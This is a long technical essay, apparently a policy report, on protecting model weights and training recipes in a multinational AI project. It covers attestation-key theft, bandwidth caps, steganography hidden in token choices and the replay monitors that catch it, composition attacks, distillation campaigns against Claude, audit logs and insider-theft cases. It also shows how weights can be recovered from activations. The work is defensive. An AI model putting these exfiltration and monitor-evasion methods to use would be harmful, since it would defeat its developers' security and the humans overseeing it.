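A researcher from member C can't easily open a server in a guarded hall, but the host state can, because its technicians replace broken parts every day and its police can order everyone else out. Companies face a milder version of this problem when they put chips abroad. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* points out that local employees, data-centre operators and governments all become possible threats, and that one poorly secured site can expose a model that is well protected everywhere else.

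In a joint project, the damage from a stolen attestation key would extend beyond one server. A host that extracted such a key could sign a false report that an unprotected machine is running the approved training program. The members' key services would accept the report and send their shares of the weight key. The host could then combine the shares and decrypt every checkpoint that uses the key. Splitting the key among five members wouldn't prevent this, because all five services would accept the same false report.

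If the key services accepted any genuine chip, the host could buy a server of the same model and tamper with it elsewhere, without touching the cluster. The services should therefore accept only chips that inspectors registered on delivery, so that the host would have to attack a machine that other members can watch.

Occasional inspections of those machines would probably miss the attack. If the host has altered one server out of 2,000 and inspectors open 50 at random, they have a 2.5% chance of finding it. They would have to open 1,800 to have a 90% chance. Controlling who reaches the servers and watching every repair is more practical.

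A starting point is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which allows only people at the highest sensitivity level to enter the protected area unescorted and requires at least two authorized people to be present at all times. Entrances have two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. The draft also calls for checking critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

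Two of these rules need changes for a joint project. The two people in the room should come from different member states, so that at least one is from outside the host state. The draft lets the organization's own security chief certify the building, although Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance that gives. In a joint project, inspectors from the other members should certify it, because the building has to keep the host out too.

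Foreign guards can't stop the host's police, but they can raise the alarm, and the other members can then refuse to release more key shares. This turns a secret theft into an open seizure, which a government may be less willing to attempt. However, machines already running would still have the key in memory.

### What current accelerators lack

For that situation, the project needs chips that erase their secrets when someone tampers with them. Thiergart and colleagues list this as a possible response to tampering and ask for protection wherever a chip holds readable data, including the cores that do the arithmetic. They also want chipmakers to guard against tampering during design and manufacturing, because a flaw built into the chip could bypass every other protection.

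They name two gaps in current commercial accelerators (the GPUs and similar chips used for training), besides the exclusion of physical attacks. One is that the chips cannot stop composition attacks, such as working out a weight from two approved averages.

Blackwell still relies on the server's processor to isolate the GPU's memory and verify its code, which helps explain why *TEE.fail* reached NVIDIA's GPUs through Intel's and AMD's processors. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator to do both itself, so that it can block the host machine's access even when an attacker controls that machine. It would block access before decrypting any data and encrypt the results before allowing access again. Accelerators would also verify each other's identity directly instead of relying on the server to identify them.

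It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that it does, whereas *The Serialized Bridge* and Verma and Drean describe unencrypted data behind a firewall. The firewall keeps out an ordinary administrator, so the difference matters little in that case. It could matter against a host state with a well-equipped laboratory, although GPU memory sits in the same package as the chip and is harder to reach than a server's memory modules. The members should get a written answer from NVIDIA before they rely on either account.

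Thiergart and colleagues consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, a promising way to avoid having to trust the server's processor. They warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must influence the chipmaker while it is still designing the chip. They leave open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for their target of 2028 or 2029. A project that orders its first cluster before then should plan on chips with these gaps and budget for permanent inspectors as well as the extra weeks of computing.

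## Limiting what leaves the cluster

Even with confidential hardware, the weights can leak through a tampered chip or one bad line of code in an approved program. The project therefore needs a limit that holds when those controls fail. Because the weights are so large, the project can limit the speed of the connection out of the weight enclave so that copying them would take too long to be useful.

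Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early statement of this idea, argued that upload limits are fairly simple to enforce and could work even on servers that an attacker has completely taken over. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was already limiting outgoing traffic in May 2025, but its limits weren't yet low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed.

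### A link too slow for the weights

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for a hard cap, enforced by hardware at the enclave's boundary that can't pass more than a set number of bits per second. The cap limits how much a thief can take in a given time, even if nobody detects the theft. They assume the weights are far larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and require other controls where this isn't true. They don't specify the size of the cap.

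A model with one trillion weights, rounded to one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the cluster's outgoing link gives the time a thief would need to copy the weights out.

| Cap | Weights at one byte each | Weights at one bit each | Three-page note (10 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 28 hours | 0.008 seconds |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 12 days | 0.08 seconds |
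| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 116 days | 0.8 seconds |

None of these caps protects the recipe. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* points out that this kind of limit restricts only the amount and rate of traffic, not its content.

The one-bit column is there because thieves can compress the weights much further than people who need to run the model quickly. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, shrank a small language model with 1.5 billion weights about sixteenfold, to roughly one bit per weight. After retraining on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge was only 1.6% lower. A model with seven billion weights, which got far less retraining, scored just 48.5% on the same test at 1.5 bits per weight. But the researchers also found signs that larger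 models compress better, so planning with the one-bit column is safer.

Brown and colleagues also estimate a thief's chance of finishing unnoticed. If the guards have a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day, a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability 0.99ᵀ. At 100 kbit/s, the chance of success is about one in 11,000 if each weight takes up one byte, but 31% if each takes up one bit.

The cap has to cover all the traffic leaving the enclave, including backups, logs and the line to the members' key services. If each of the cluster's 2,000 servers had its own 100 kbit/s link, together they could send out the weights, stored at one byte each, in 11 hours. The host's technicians could lay a second cable, so inspectors from the other members need to check the wiring as well as the device that enforces the cap.

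Thiergart and colleagues allow larger transfers on encrypted physical media. A single disk can hold the whole model, so custodians from two member states should carry each disk together.

### What a thousand readers need

Suppose the model is writing to 1,000 staff at 50 tokens a second each, at 4 bytes per token. This takes 1.6 Mbit/s, so the bandwidth cap can't be lower than that. At that speed, someone could copy out the weights in 58 days at one byte each, or in about a week at one bit each. The assumption that outputs are small therefore fails for text alone, even if nobody exports activations.

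People don't read that fast, though. A reader gets through about five words, or seven tokens, a second, and nobody reads all day. A quota of one megabyte per person per day allows about 300 pages. For 1,000 people, that averages 93 kbit/s over 24 hours, or 278 kbit/s if it is all sent during an eight-hour working day.

AI agents would use up this quota quickly, so the project could run them inside the enclave and let out only their conclusions. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a similar setup in which the protected model writes a high-level plan for an experiment and less capable models outside the enclave carry it out.

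The project also needs a quota for each member state, or a member could get more data out by sending more staff. If each of the five members sends 200 staff, two colluding members could take out 400 megabytes a day. They would need almost seven years to take out the one-byte weights and 312 days for the one-bit weights. But the whole recipe fits in about a megabyte, so one person could take it out in a day without exceeding their own quota.

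### Files that staff take home

The network around the enclaves has no outside connection, and the draft standard bans wireless devices from the rooms where staff use it. Weights that got past the cap would therefore accumulate on a machine in the outer network until someone found a way to carry them out of the building. Some files must still leave, because staff have to publish papers and report to their governments.

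Human reviewers can check those files, but not everything that staff read on their screens. If each of 1,000 people reads ten pages of output a day and a reviewer needs two minutes per page, reading it all once would take 42 full-time reviewers. Staff would also have to wait for every answer.

Recipe secrets are also hard to catch because reviewers can recognize a secret only if they know it. The data team would have to check outgoing files for hints about the data mix, and the optimizer team for hints about the optimizer, so each team would see much of what the other members' staff send home. If secretariat staff did all the checking instead, they would need to know the whole recipe, as the integrators do.

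### Data hidden in ordinary answers

A careless thief might send the weights out as long rows of numbers, which a simple filter can catch. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes this filter and another that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. Neither stops steganography, which hides data in text that looks normal to a human reviewer. When two words are about equally likely to come next, a tampered server can pick one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1.

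Replaying the answer can expose the tampering. The server chooses each token using the model's probabilities and random numbers generated from a recorded starting value, called a seed. A second, trusted server given the same prompt and seed should choose the same tokens. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to under 0.5%. At that share, smuggling out the weights would take about 32 years instead of 58 days, or four years instead of a week for one-bit weights.

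The trusted server has to be somewhere the thief can't access, which is hard to arrange if the thief is the host state. Replay also doesn't catch an approved program that prints the weights, because the program prints the same weights when it is rerun on the trusted server.

Honest servers sometimes produce mismatches too, since tiny rounding differences can reverse a near-tie between two tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one mismatch in 41–87% of honest answers, depending on the model. When they set the earlier method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, it raised one in nearly every stream of 250 honest answers. In a joint project, a false alarm could mean accusing a government of theft.

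Their own monitor builds up evidence over many answers. It looks for mismatches where the two candidate tokens weren't close, since rounding rarely explains those. Let q be the share of honest answers that contain such a mismatch, measured in advance and rounded up for safety. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. With q at 0.05 and λ at 2, the score is multiplied by 2.9 after a suspicious answer and by 0.9 after any other. For an honest server, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If a thief raises the share of suspicious answers to 30%, the score typically reaches 200 after about 22 answers. (The full method runs seven such scores for different gaps, adjusts λ as it goes and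 averages the results.)

With the alarm set at 200, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while the prompts and software resemble those used to measure q, and a research cluster changes its software often. In tests on four models, the monitor detected every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

A thief who does know the seed can hide data only in the near-ties. On one model, such a thief hid 0.03 bits per token without triggering an alarm in 250 answers. Even if all 1,000 readers' answers carried data at that rate, stealing the one-bit weights would take about 21 years.

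Roughly 30 answers of about 280 tokens each would be enough to leak the 256-bit key that decrypts the stored weights. A host that had already copied the encrypted checkpoints could then decrypt them, so the program that writes answers should never hold that key.

### Harmless features that leak together

Composition attacks, which combine permitted operations, can also get around limits on outputs. Suppose the platform rounds every reported loss to two decimal places, to hide the small changes that could reveal the learning rate. It also lets users set an alert that shows whether the loss has fallen below a chosen threshold by a given step. A user who sees a loss of 2.50 knows that the true value lies between 2.495 and 2.505, and an alert set at 2.500 shows which half of that range it is in. Ten repeats of the same job, each with the threshold in the middle of the remaining range, narrow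 the range to about 0.00001, so the rounding hides almost nothing.

Anthropic's commercial service had a leak of this kind. The service hides Claude's written reasoning from customers and gives them a coded reference, which they can send back so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot AI saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. Another developer sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. An output filter therefore also needs a limit on failed attempts.

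The project should check every new platform feature against all existing ones. It can also keep a running count of how much each government has learned about each secret. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so ten answers can be enough to identify a learning rate among a thousand possible values. Although the count can't protect a single number for long, it can help protect a long data recipe.

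*Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (Das, 2026), a working draft of an internet standard, lists accumulation and rollback among the problems to solve. If an administrator can restore the counters from an old backup, a government that has used up its allowance gets a new allowance. The counters therefore need protection from the people who run the cluster.

### Copying the model through its answers

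A member can also get much of the model's ability by distillation, without taking any weights. The member needs a reasonable starting model and some chips, but far fewer than the project used.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's own logs. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic described a much larger campaign, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, by operators affiliated with Alibaba. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that US security agencies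 have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including all four in the table below.

The table compares these campaigns with what one member could collect under the quota of one megabyte per person per day. At 2 kilobytes per answer, the member's 200 staff could collect 100,000 answers a day.

| Developer | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Time one member would need |
|---|---|---|
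| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 days |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 days |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | Over 151 million | About 4 years |

A quota that protects the weights for years thus allows a sizeable distillation campaign within weeks. Answers that include long reasoning or computer code take up more space, so a member would collect fewer of them. But Anthropic found in its experiments that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled in this way usually perform much worse than the original. A departing member would probably end up with a useful model that is still clearly worse than the project's, so the project would lose less than if the member took the weights.

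Detecting distillation requires looking at many prompts together. In Anthropic's example, a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst seems ordinary until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A joint project has an advantage because every account belongs to a known person, so nobody can open thousands of false ones. But its staff have good reasons to send repetitive prompts. A standard test may contain thousands of similar questions, and the post-training team may generate millions of answers to train the next model.

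The project can keep this bulk work inside the enclave, where the answers go into a sealed dataset or a scoring program and only the scores leave. People then need a quota only for what they read themselves. At 100 kilobytes a day, or about 30 pages, one member would need 15 days to match DeepSeek's total and three and a half years to match MiniMax's. Removing the model's written reasoning would make the answers less useful for distillation, but researchers who study how the model reaches its answers would need an exception.

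## Recording access and reading the records

Output limits still let each member of staff take a few pages out of the building every day, and a few pages can hold a training secret. The project can't prevent this without stopping the work, but it can keep an access log, a record of who used, requested or changed what, and when. The log gives the project a chance of catching a thief who needs several attempts. After a leak, it can also help the members work out which secrets they have lost and which colleagues were not involved.

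### What to write down

Most entries cost little to collect, because every job already passes through the training platform.

| Event | What to record | What the entry can later prove |
|---|---|---|
| Access grant | Who asked, who approved, which rights, expiry date | That a person could open a file on a given day, and who allowed it |
| Job | User, hash of the code, reviewers' signatures | Which program ran and who approved it |
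| Use of a sealed component | Name and exact version | How often each government's staff used it, and which versions they could compare |
| Checkpoint read | Program, machine, number of bytes | Whether a program read more of the weights than its task required |
| Export | Recipient, size, hash of the file | That a leaked file is identical to one a named person received |
| Query on activations | Model, layers, number of inputs, bytes returned | How much of the model's internals a person has seen |
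| Transfer between compartments | Both compartments, approvers, hash of the document | Everything a team, or its government, has received from another team |

If an AI agent does the work, the entry should name both the agent and the person who launched it. Otherwise, if the agent reads ten thousand files in one night, that person might appear to have read them.

The hash of an exported file identifies only exact copies. A retyped version has a different hash, so the project should also keep the exported files themselves, encrypted. If 1,000 national staff each export one megabyte a day, the files total 250 gigabytes in a working year, which fits on one disk.

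Two separate systems should record the most important events. For example, if the platform's entries for Tuesday add up to 40 megabytes of exports but the device that enforces the bandwidth cap counted 55, then 15 megabytes left the enclave without an entry, and the members can start by investigating Tuesday's exports.

A log can also attribute an entry to the wrong person, even when the system works correctly. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* recounts from the indictment that in December 2023 a colleague scanned the badge of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on three days when Ding was in China. The door system recorded the badge correctly, and investigators discovered the deception from video of the entrance when they already had other reasons to suspect Ding.

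### Making later changes visible

The administrators who run the log could edit it. A hash chain makes such edits visible by calculating each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

In a toy hash chain, each new hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the new entry, and dividing by 997. The chain starts at 1, and each of its four entries is the number of kilobytes that one job exported. An administrator later changes the second entry from 900 to 9 to protect a friend.

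| Job | Kilobytes exported | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 900 | 301 | 407 |
| 3 | 20 | 378 | 673 |
| 4 | 65 | 816 | 988 |

The change alters every later hash. A member who wrote down 816 that evening and recalculates the chain a year later will get 988. With a rule this simple, the administrator could adjust the fourth entry until the last hash was 816 again. Real logs use 256-bit hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to do this with them.

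The hash chain can't expose tampering by an administrator who holds the only copy, because anyone who can edit the entries can also recalculate the hashes. Each member therefore needs to receive the latest hash in its own country, outside the host state. Sending a 32-byte hash every minute uses 46 kilobytes a day and leaves an administrator about a minute to alter an entry unnoticed.

With only the hashes, members could tell that someone had changed the log but couldn't recover the original entries, so each member should hold a full copy too. If the project employs 2,000 people, including national staff, the secretariat, operators and guards, and each generates 500 entries a day at 200 bytes per entry, the log grows by 200 megabytes a day. Sending that through a 100 kbit/s link takes almost four and a half hours, so the project has to allow for the log when it sets the bandwidth cap.

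The project can arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree so that a member can later show a court one entry without handing over the rest. Software hashes each entry, then combines and hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, a member supplies the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the court recalculates the root. For a log of a million entries, the proof requires 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

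### Keeping the recipe out of the log

Giving every member a copy of the log creates a new leak, because A's government would receive a daily account of what D's team did. A researcher who names a job "lr-0.0003-long-warmup" puts part of the recipe in the log. The platform should therefore assign meaningless job names and offer no free-text fields, since a dishonest researcher could also use such fields to send secrets home.

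Hashes in the log can also reveal what a file contains. If a file holds only a learning rate, anyone can hash a thousand likely values and see which one matches the logged hash. The platform can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it. The team that owns the file keeps the number and reveals it only to prove what the file contained.

Patterns of use are harder to hide. If every team switches to a new version of the optimizer within two days, the other members can guess that the optimizer team has found an improvement.

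It is probably safest to encrypt the entries first and build the chain from the encrypted versions. Every member could then hold the whole log and check that nobody had altered it, but read only the entries about its own staff. The secretariat's auditors would read the rest. The members could split the decryption keys as they split the weight key, so that any three of the five can open the relevant entries for an investigation. Each compartment should have a different key for each month, or a single investigation would open the entire archive.

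### Five hundred false alarms

Nobody can read a million entries a day, so software has to flag the unusual ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such software even at their lowest security level, where sensors check for known attack patterns and for anomalies such as unusual transfers from research files. It works better against outsiders than against insiders, because an insider's theft looks much like their normal work.

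Theft is also rare, which makes most alarms false. With 2,000 people working 250 days, the project has 500,000 staff-days a year. Suppose a detector raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of them, and one insider steals files on five days, all of which it catches. Investigators then get about 505 alarms:

true alarms / all alarms = 5 / (5 + 500) ≈ 1%

That is two alarms per working day, which a small team could handle, but the effect on staff is worse. An honest person has a 22% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year, so about 440 people would come under suspicion. In a joint project, the governments of their member states may also want an explanation.

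Investigators could wait until the same person has triggered three alarms within a year. If false alarms were random, only about four honest people would trigger that many. But false alarms aren't entirely random, because someone with an unusual job will set off the detector repeatedly. Waiting also gives a thief more time, and a recipe can be stolen in one day.

The project could also monitor fewer people. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues scales monitoring with the sensitivity of the job, from periodic checks to intensive monitoring of how people use compartmented systems. If the detector covered only the 50 people who read the whole recipe or handle the weights, it would raise about 13 false alarms a year. If the insider were one of the 50, nearly 30% of the alarms would be true. The project would have to accept weaker monitoring of everyone else.

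A detector that relies on access records cannot catch a theft that leaves no entry in them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers tried to pick up sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking around. The testers succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

### Bait files and marked copies

A bait file, often called a canary, raises far fewer false alarms because nobody needs to open it for their work. For example, a folder called "arch-next" among the architecture team's files might contain a plausible design that doesn't work. Anyone who opens it is curious, looking for something else or collecting files. An AI agent told to search everything will also open the bait and set off a false alarm, so the platform should hide these files from agents' ordinary searches.

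Marked copies, like the summary that Dr. Chen receives at level 4, let the project trace a leaked copy to the person who received it. Small differences in wording can serve as the mark. If a document has ten places where either of two phrases would do, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, enough to give each of the 1,000 national staff a different one.

Paraphrasing the document removes the mark. Two people who compare their copies will typically find that about half the marked places differ, and they can rewrite those. A mark also identifies only the copy. The thief may have photographed a colleague's screen, so the project should check the mark against the log before it accuses anyone.

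A stolen recipe may also be discovered through a new model trained with it, rather than through a leaked document. The project could plant a few hundred invented facts in its labelled training data, with a different set in each copy that a team can read. If a former member's model later repeated one set, the project would have evidence of which copy the data came from. This would not help if the member had taken only a new optimizer.

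### What the logs showed at Google and xAI

Two recent American cases show how late a company can notice a theft that its own systems recorded. Ding worked on software that helps Google's chips train large models. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) says Google was then recording badge scans, the network addresses of logins, and transfers to outside storage such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Automated tools and analysts regularly reviewed these records.

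According to the indictment, from May 2022 to May 2023 Ding copied text from internal files into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one from the US Department of Justice cited more than 1,000. The files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

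Google detected a further upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The Wire China reports that on 29 December, security staff received a tip about his activities in Beijing and went through the activity logs from his laptop. They found the uploads from the previous year, the first of which he had made 19 months earlier.

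Google already had records of these uploads, but checking only Ding's last few weeks before resigning would have missed them all. A joint project should therefore respond to any confirmed breach by searching the records of everything the person responsible has done, whatever explanation they give. It also has to keep its logs for several years. If Google had deleted its logs after 12 months, it would have lost the evidence of the first seven months of uploads.

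In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge acquitted him of the espionage counts in August and sentenced him in September to one day less than a year in prison. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal.

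Elon Musk's xAI noticed its loss much sooner. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, of copying confidential files from his work laptop on 25 July 2025. Li resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. On his last day, 1 August, he certified that he had returned everything. According to the complaint, he had renamed and compressed the files and deleted the laptop's system logs. xAI found the transfer on 11 August, 17 days after the copying and after Li had left, in a routine review of logs from its security software. This suggests that the software kept its own records where Li couldn't delete them.

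xAI says that Li admitted the theft in writing with his lawyer present. But he changed the password to the account that held the files on the day he received xAI's demand letter, and his lawyer later told the company that he didn't remember the new one. A judge issued a temporary restraining order against him on 2 September. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li's lawyer objected to parts of it because they might force him to incriminate himself. A project can't count on a suspect's help, so its own records have to be good enough without it.

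xAI also sued OpenAI, and lost. The judge dismissed the suit for a second time, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* quotes her describing as "routine" the questions OpenAI had asked Li about his past projects. Even with a stronger case, it would have been hard to show that OpenAI had used the code. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that nobody may be able to tell whether stolen code contributed to a model's abilities without deep access to the defendant's systems. A project would face the same difficulty with a former member's national laboratory, which is even less likely to open its doors.

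### When the suspect has gone home

Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, nine days after the tip. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January. If the tip had come two weeks later, Ding would probably have been in China, and American prosecutors could not have tried him even with a full set of logs.

This would be common in a joint project, because national staff are expected to return to their home countries. Many states don't extradite their own citizens, and a government that had asked for the secret would have little reason to make an exception.

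Even then, a log shows the members which files the person opened and exported, so they can replace any exposed keys and stop spending money on guarding a secret that is already out. They can also clear the colleagues who never had access.

Punishing whoever received the secret is harder. Lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the people responsible are abroad, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft*. It describes the first American sanctions for trade-secret theft, imposed in February 2026 under a law that lets the president block a foreign company's property in the United States. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's start-up, an investor in it and three linked companies. China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in response, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions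 on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

Members of a joint project could hardly keep working together if they treated each other this way. It would be better to write milder penalties into the founding agreement, such as suspending a member's staff from a compartment or keeping part of a deposit. A tribunal could then decide the case using a log that all five members hold identical copies of, so nobody would have to rely on the host's account of what happened.

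The tribunal would still have to decide whether the government was involved, because a log can't show that. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge acquitted Ding because the trial had produced no sign that he intended to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The logs showed what he had copied but not whom he had copied it for. A member accused of theft could likewise say that its researcher had acted alone. The agreement could avoid this dispute by making each member responsible for what its staff take, whether or not it asked them to.

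### How closely the project may watch its staff

Privacy and employment law limit what the project may record, and the limits depend on where the cluster is and who employs the staff. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation allows an employer to collect only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose, and requires it to delete the data once that need ends. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that have serious consequences, so an anomaly score alone shouldn't be enough to send a researcher home.

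Staff also have to know about the monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. One reason was that the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had told him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. In Germany, a works council elected by employees has a say before a company introduces technology that can monitor them.

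These rules conflict most directly with keeping logs for years. Splitting the decryption keys among the members would help the project justify long storage, since nobody could browse old entries out of curiosity. But the entries would still be personal data, so the project would need to set and defend a deletion date.

Many national staff will remain employees of their own governments, which may not accept foreigners reading the messages staff send home. The project can avoid most of this dispute by recording only what people do on its own systems. It should also leave some contacts out of the log, such as messages to the complaints office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for protecting whistleblowers from level 2 upward, and that protection would be weak if a manager could look up who had complained.

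Before their first login, staff should sign a notice listing what the project records, how long it keeps the entries and who can open them. This weakens security only slightly, because a thief who knows about the log still has to use the platform. The notice can mention that bait files exist without saying where they are.

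## Letting researchers study activations

Under the access table, the model-study team, which includes staff from all five members, may read activations. But a researcher who collects enough activations can calculate the sealed weights. The access log can record every query on activations, though someone still has to decide which ones to allow.

### What researchers use them for

A model's answers don't show why it gave them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, look for activations that represent a fact or a concept, then change them to see whether the answer changes. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave an open model the words "The truth is the" and set three activations in a middle layer to 10. This reversed the meaning of the model's output, for instance by making it write "lie" instead of "truth".

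Researchers can also use activations to monitor a model for safety. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. The total indicates whether the model is representing something in particular. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) trained such probes on an open model with a secret four-digit PIN in its prompt. After training on only 90 PINs, the best probe identified the first digit of new PINs 97.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A project could train similar probes to look for signs of deception, though deception is much less clearly defined than a digit.

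The PIN result also shows that activations can leak the text being processed. The model-study team is allowed to use the sealed training data but not read it, and it could work out some of the text if it saw the activations for that data. The platform should therefore return activations only for text the researcher is allowed to read.

A third use is finding unstable layers. During training, the activations in one layer sometimes grow until the loss jumps, and engineers need to know where the growth began. One number per layer, such as the average size of its activations, is often enough to find this.

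Companies have little experience giving outsiders this kind of access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most current outside evaluations as having access only to outputs. Hurel and colleagues cite the argument that evaluators who see only outputs can misidentify why a model gave an answer. They propose showing evaluators selected activations at a middle level of access and all activations only at the highest level.

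### How to calculate a layer's weights

Most of a language model's weights are in linear layers, where each output is a sum of the inputs multiplied by weights. Take a layer with two inputs and one output. One token has inputs 1 and 2 and output 8, and another has inputs 3 and 1 and output 9:

w₁ + 2w₂ = 8

3w₁ + w₂ = 9

The only solution is w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so two tokens have revealed both weights.

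The same method works for a full-sized layer. Write W for its matrix of weights, X for the inputs and Y for the outputs, with one column per token. Then Y = WX. If there are as many tokens as inputs, and no token's inputs are a combination of the others', X has an inverse and

W = YX⁻¹

A layer with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs therefore needs 8,192 tokens, or about ten pages of text.

| Matrix | Numbers | Size at two bytes each |
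|---|---|---|
| Inputs X | 8,192 × 8,192 | 134 MB |
| Outputs Y | 28,672 × 8,192 | 470 MB |
| Weights W | 28,672 × 8,192 | 470 MB |

The thief has to export 604 megabytes of activations to obtain 470 megabytes of weights, so this method is slower than copying the weights directly and doesn't get around the bandwidth cap. At 100 kbit/s, stealing one such layer takes 13 hours, and stealing a model with a trillion weights takes more than five years. But a file of weights leaving the enclave is obviously suspicious, while exported activations could pass as part of the model-study team's normal work.

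Two shortcuts reduce the volume of exported data. A researcher who can set activations as well as read them can set one input to 1 and the others to 0, so that the outputs are one column of W. Repeating this for each input yields the whole matrix without exporting X. Alternatively, a researcher whose code runs inside the enclave can solve for W there and compress it before sending it out. At one bit per weight, this layer would take 29 megabytes.

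### When the calculation fails

Rounding can ruin the calculation if the tokens are too similar. Suppose the two tokens in the small example had inputs (1, 2) and (1, 2.01). Their true outputs are 8 and 8.03, but both become 8.0 when rounded to one decimal place. The equations then give w₁ = 8 and w₂ = 0 instead of the correct w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3.

Activations in the common two-byte format have only two or three significant digits, and many tokens in ordinary text produce similar ones. A thief can compensate by collecting more tokens than the minimum and finding the weights that fit them best:

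W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. If the errors are random, four times as many tokens cut the error in half, but the thief then has to export 2.4 gigabytes for this one layer.

The tokens also have to vary in every direction, or part of W remains unknown. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, built a toy network in which 87.5% of the numbers in one matrix could change without affecting any output, because the inputs never used them. This is weaker protection than it sounds, because a thief can make a working copy without the weights that ordinary text never uses.

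Both sides of the layer must be visible too. Someone who sees only an output of 6 can't tell whether it is 2 × 3 or 1 × 6. In the same way, for any matrix G that has an inverse,

Y = WX = (WG)(G⁻¹X)

so the outputs alone fit endless combinations of weights and inputs. They do reveal how many inputs the layer has, however. Each column of Y contains 28,672 numbers, but it is always a mixture of the same 8,192 columns of W. Once someone has collected more than 8,192 outputs, each new one is a combination of earlier ones.

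### What customers learned from output scores

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) applied this last fact to commercial models. A model's final layer turns its last activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the models in the study had between one thousand and a few thousand activations there. The number of linearly independent score lists, known as the rank, therefore gives the model's width, and the lists together reveal the final layer up to an unknown G.

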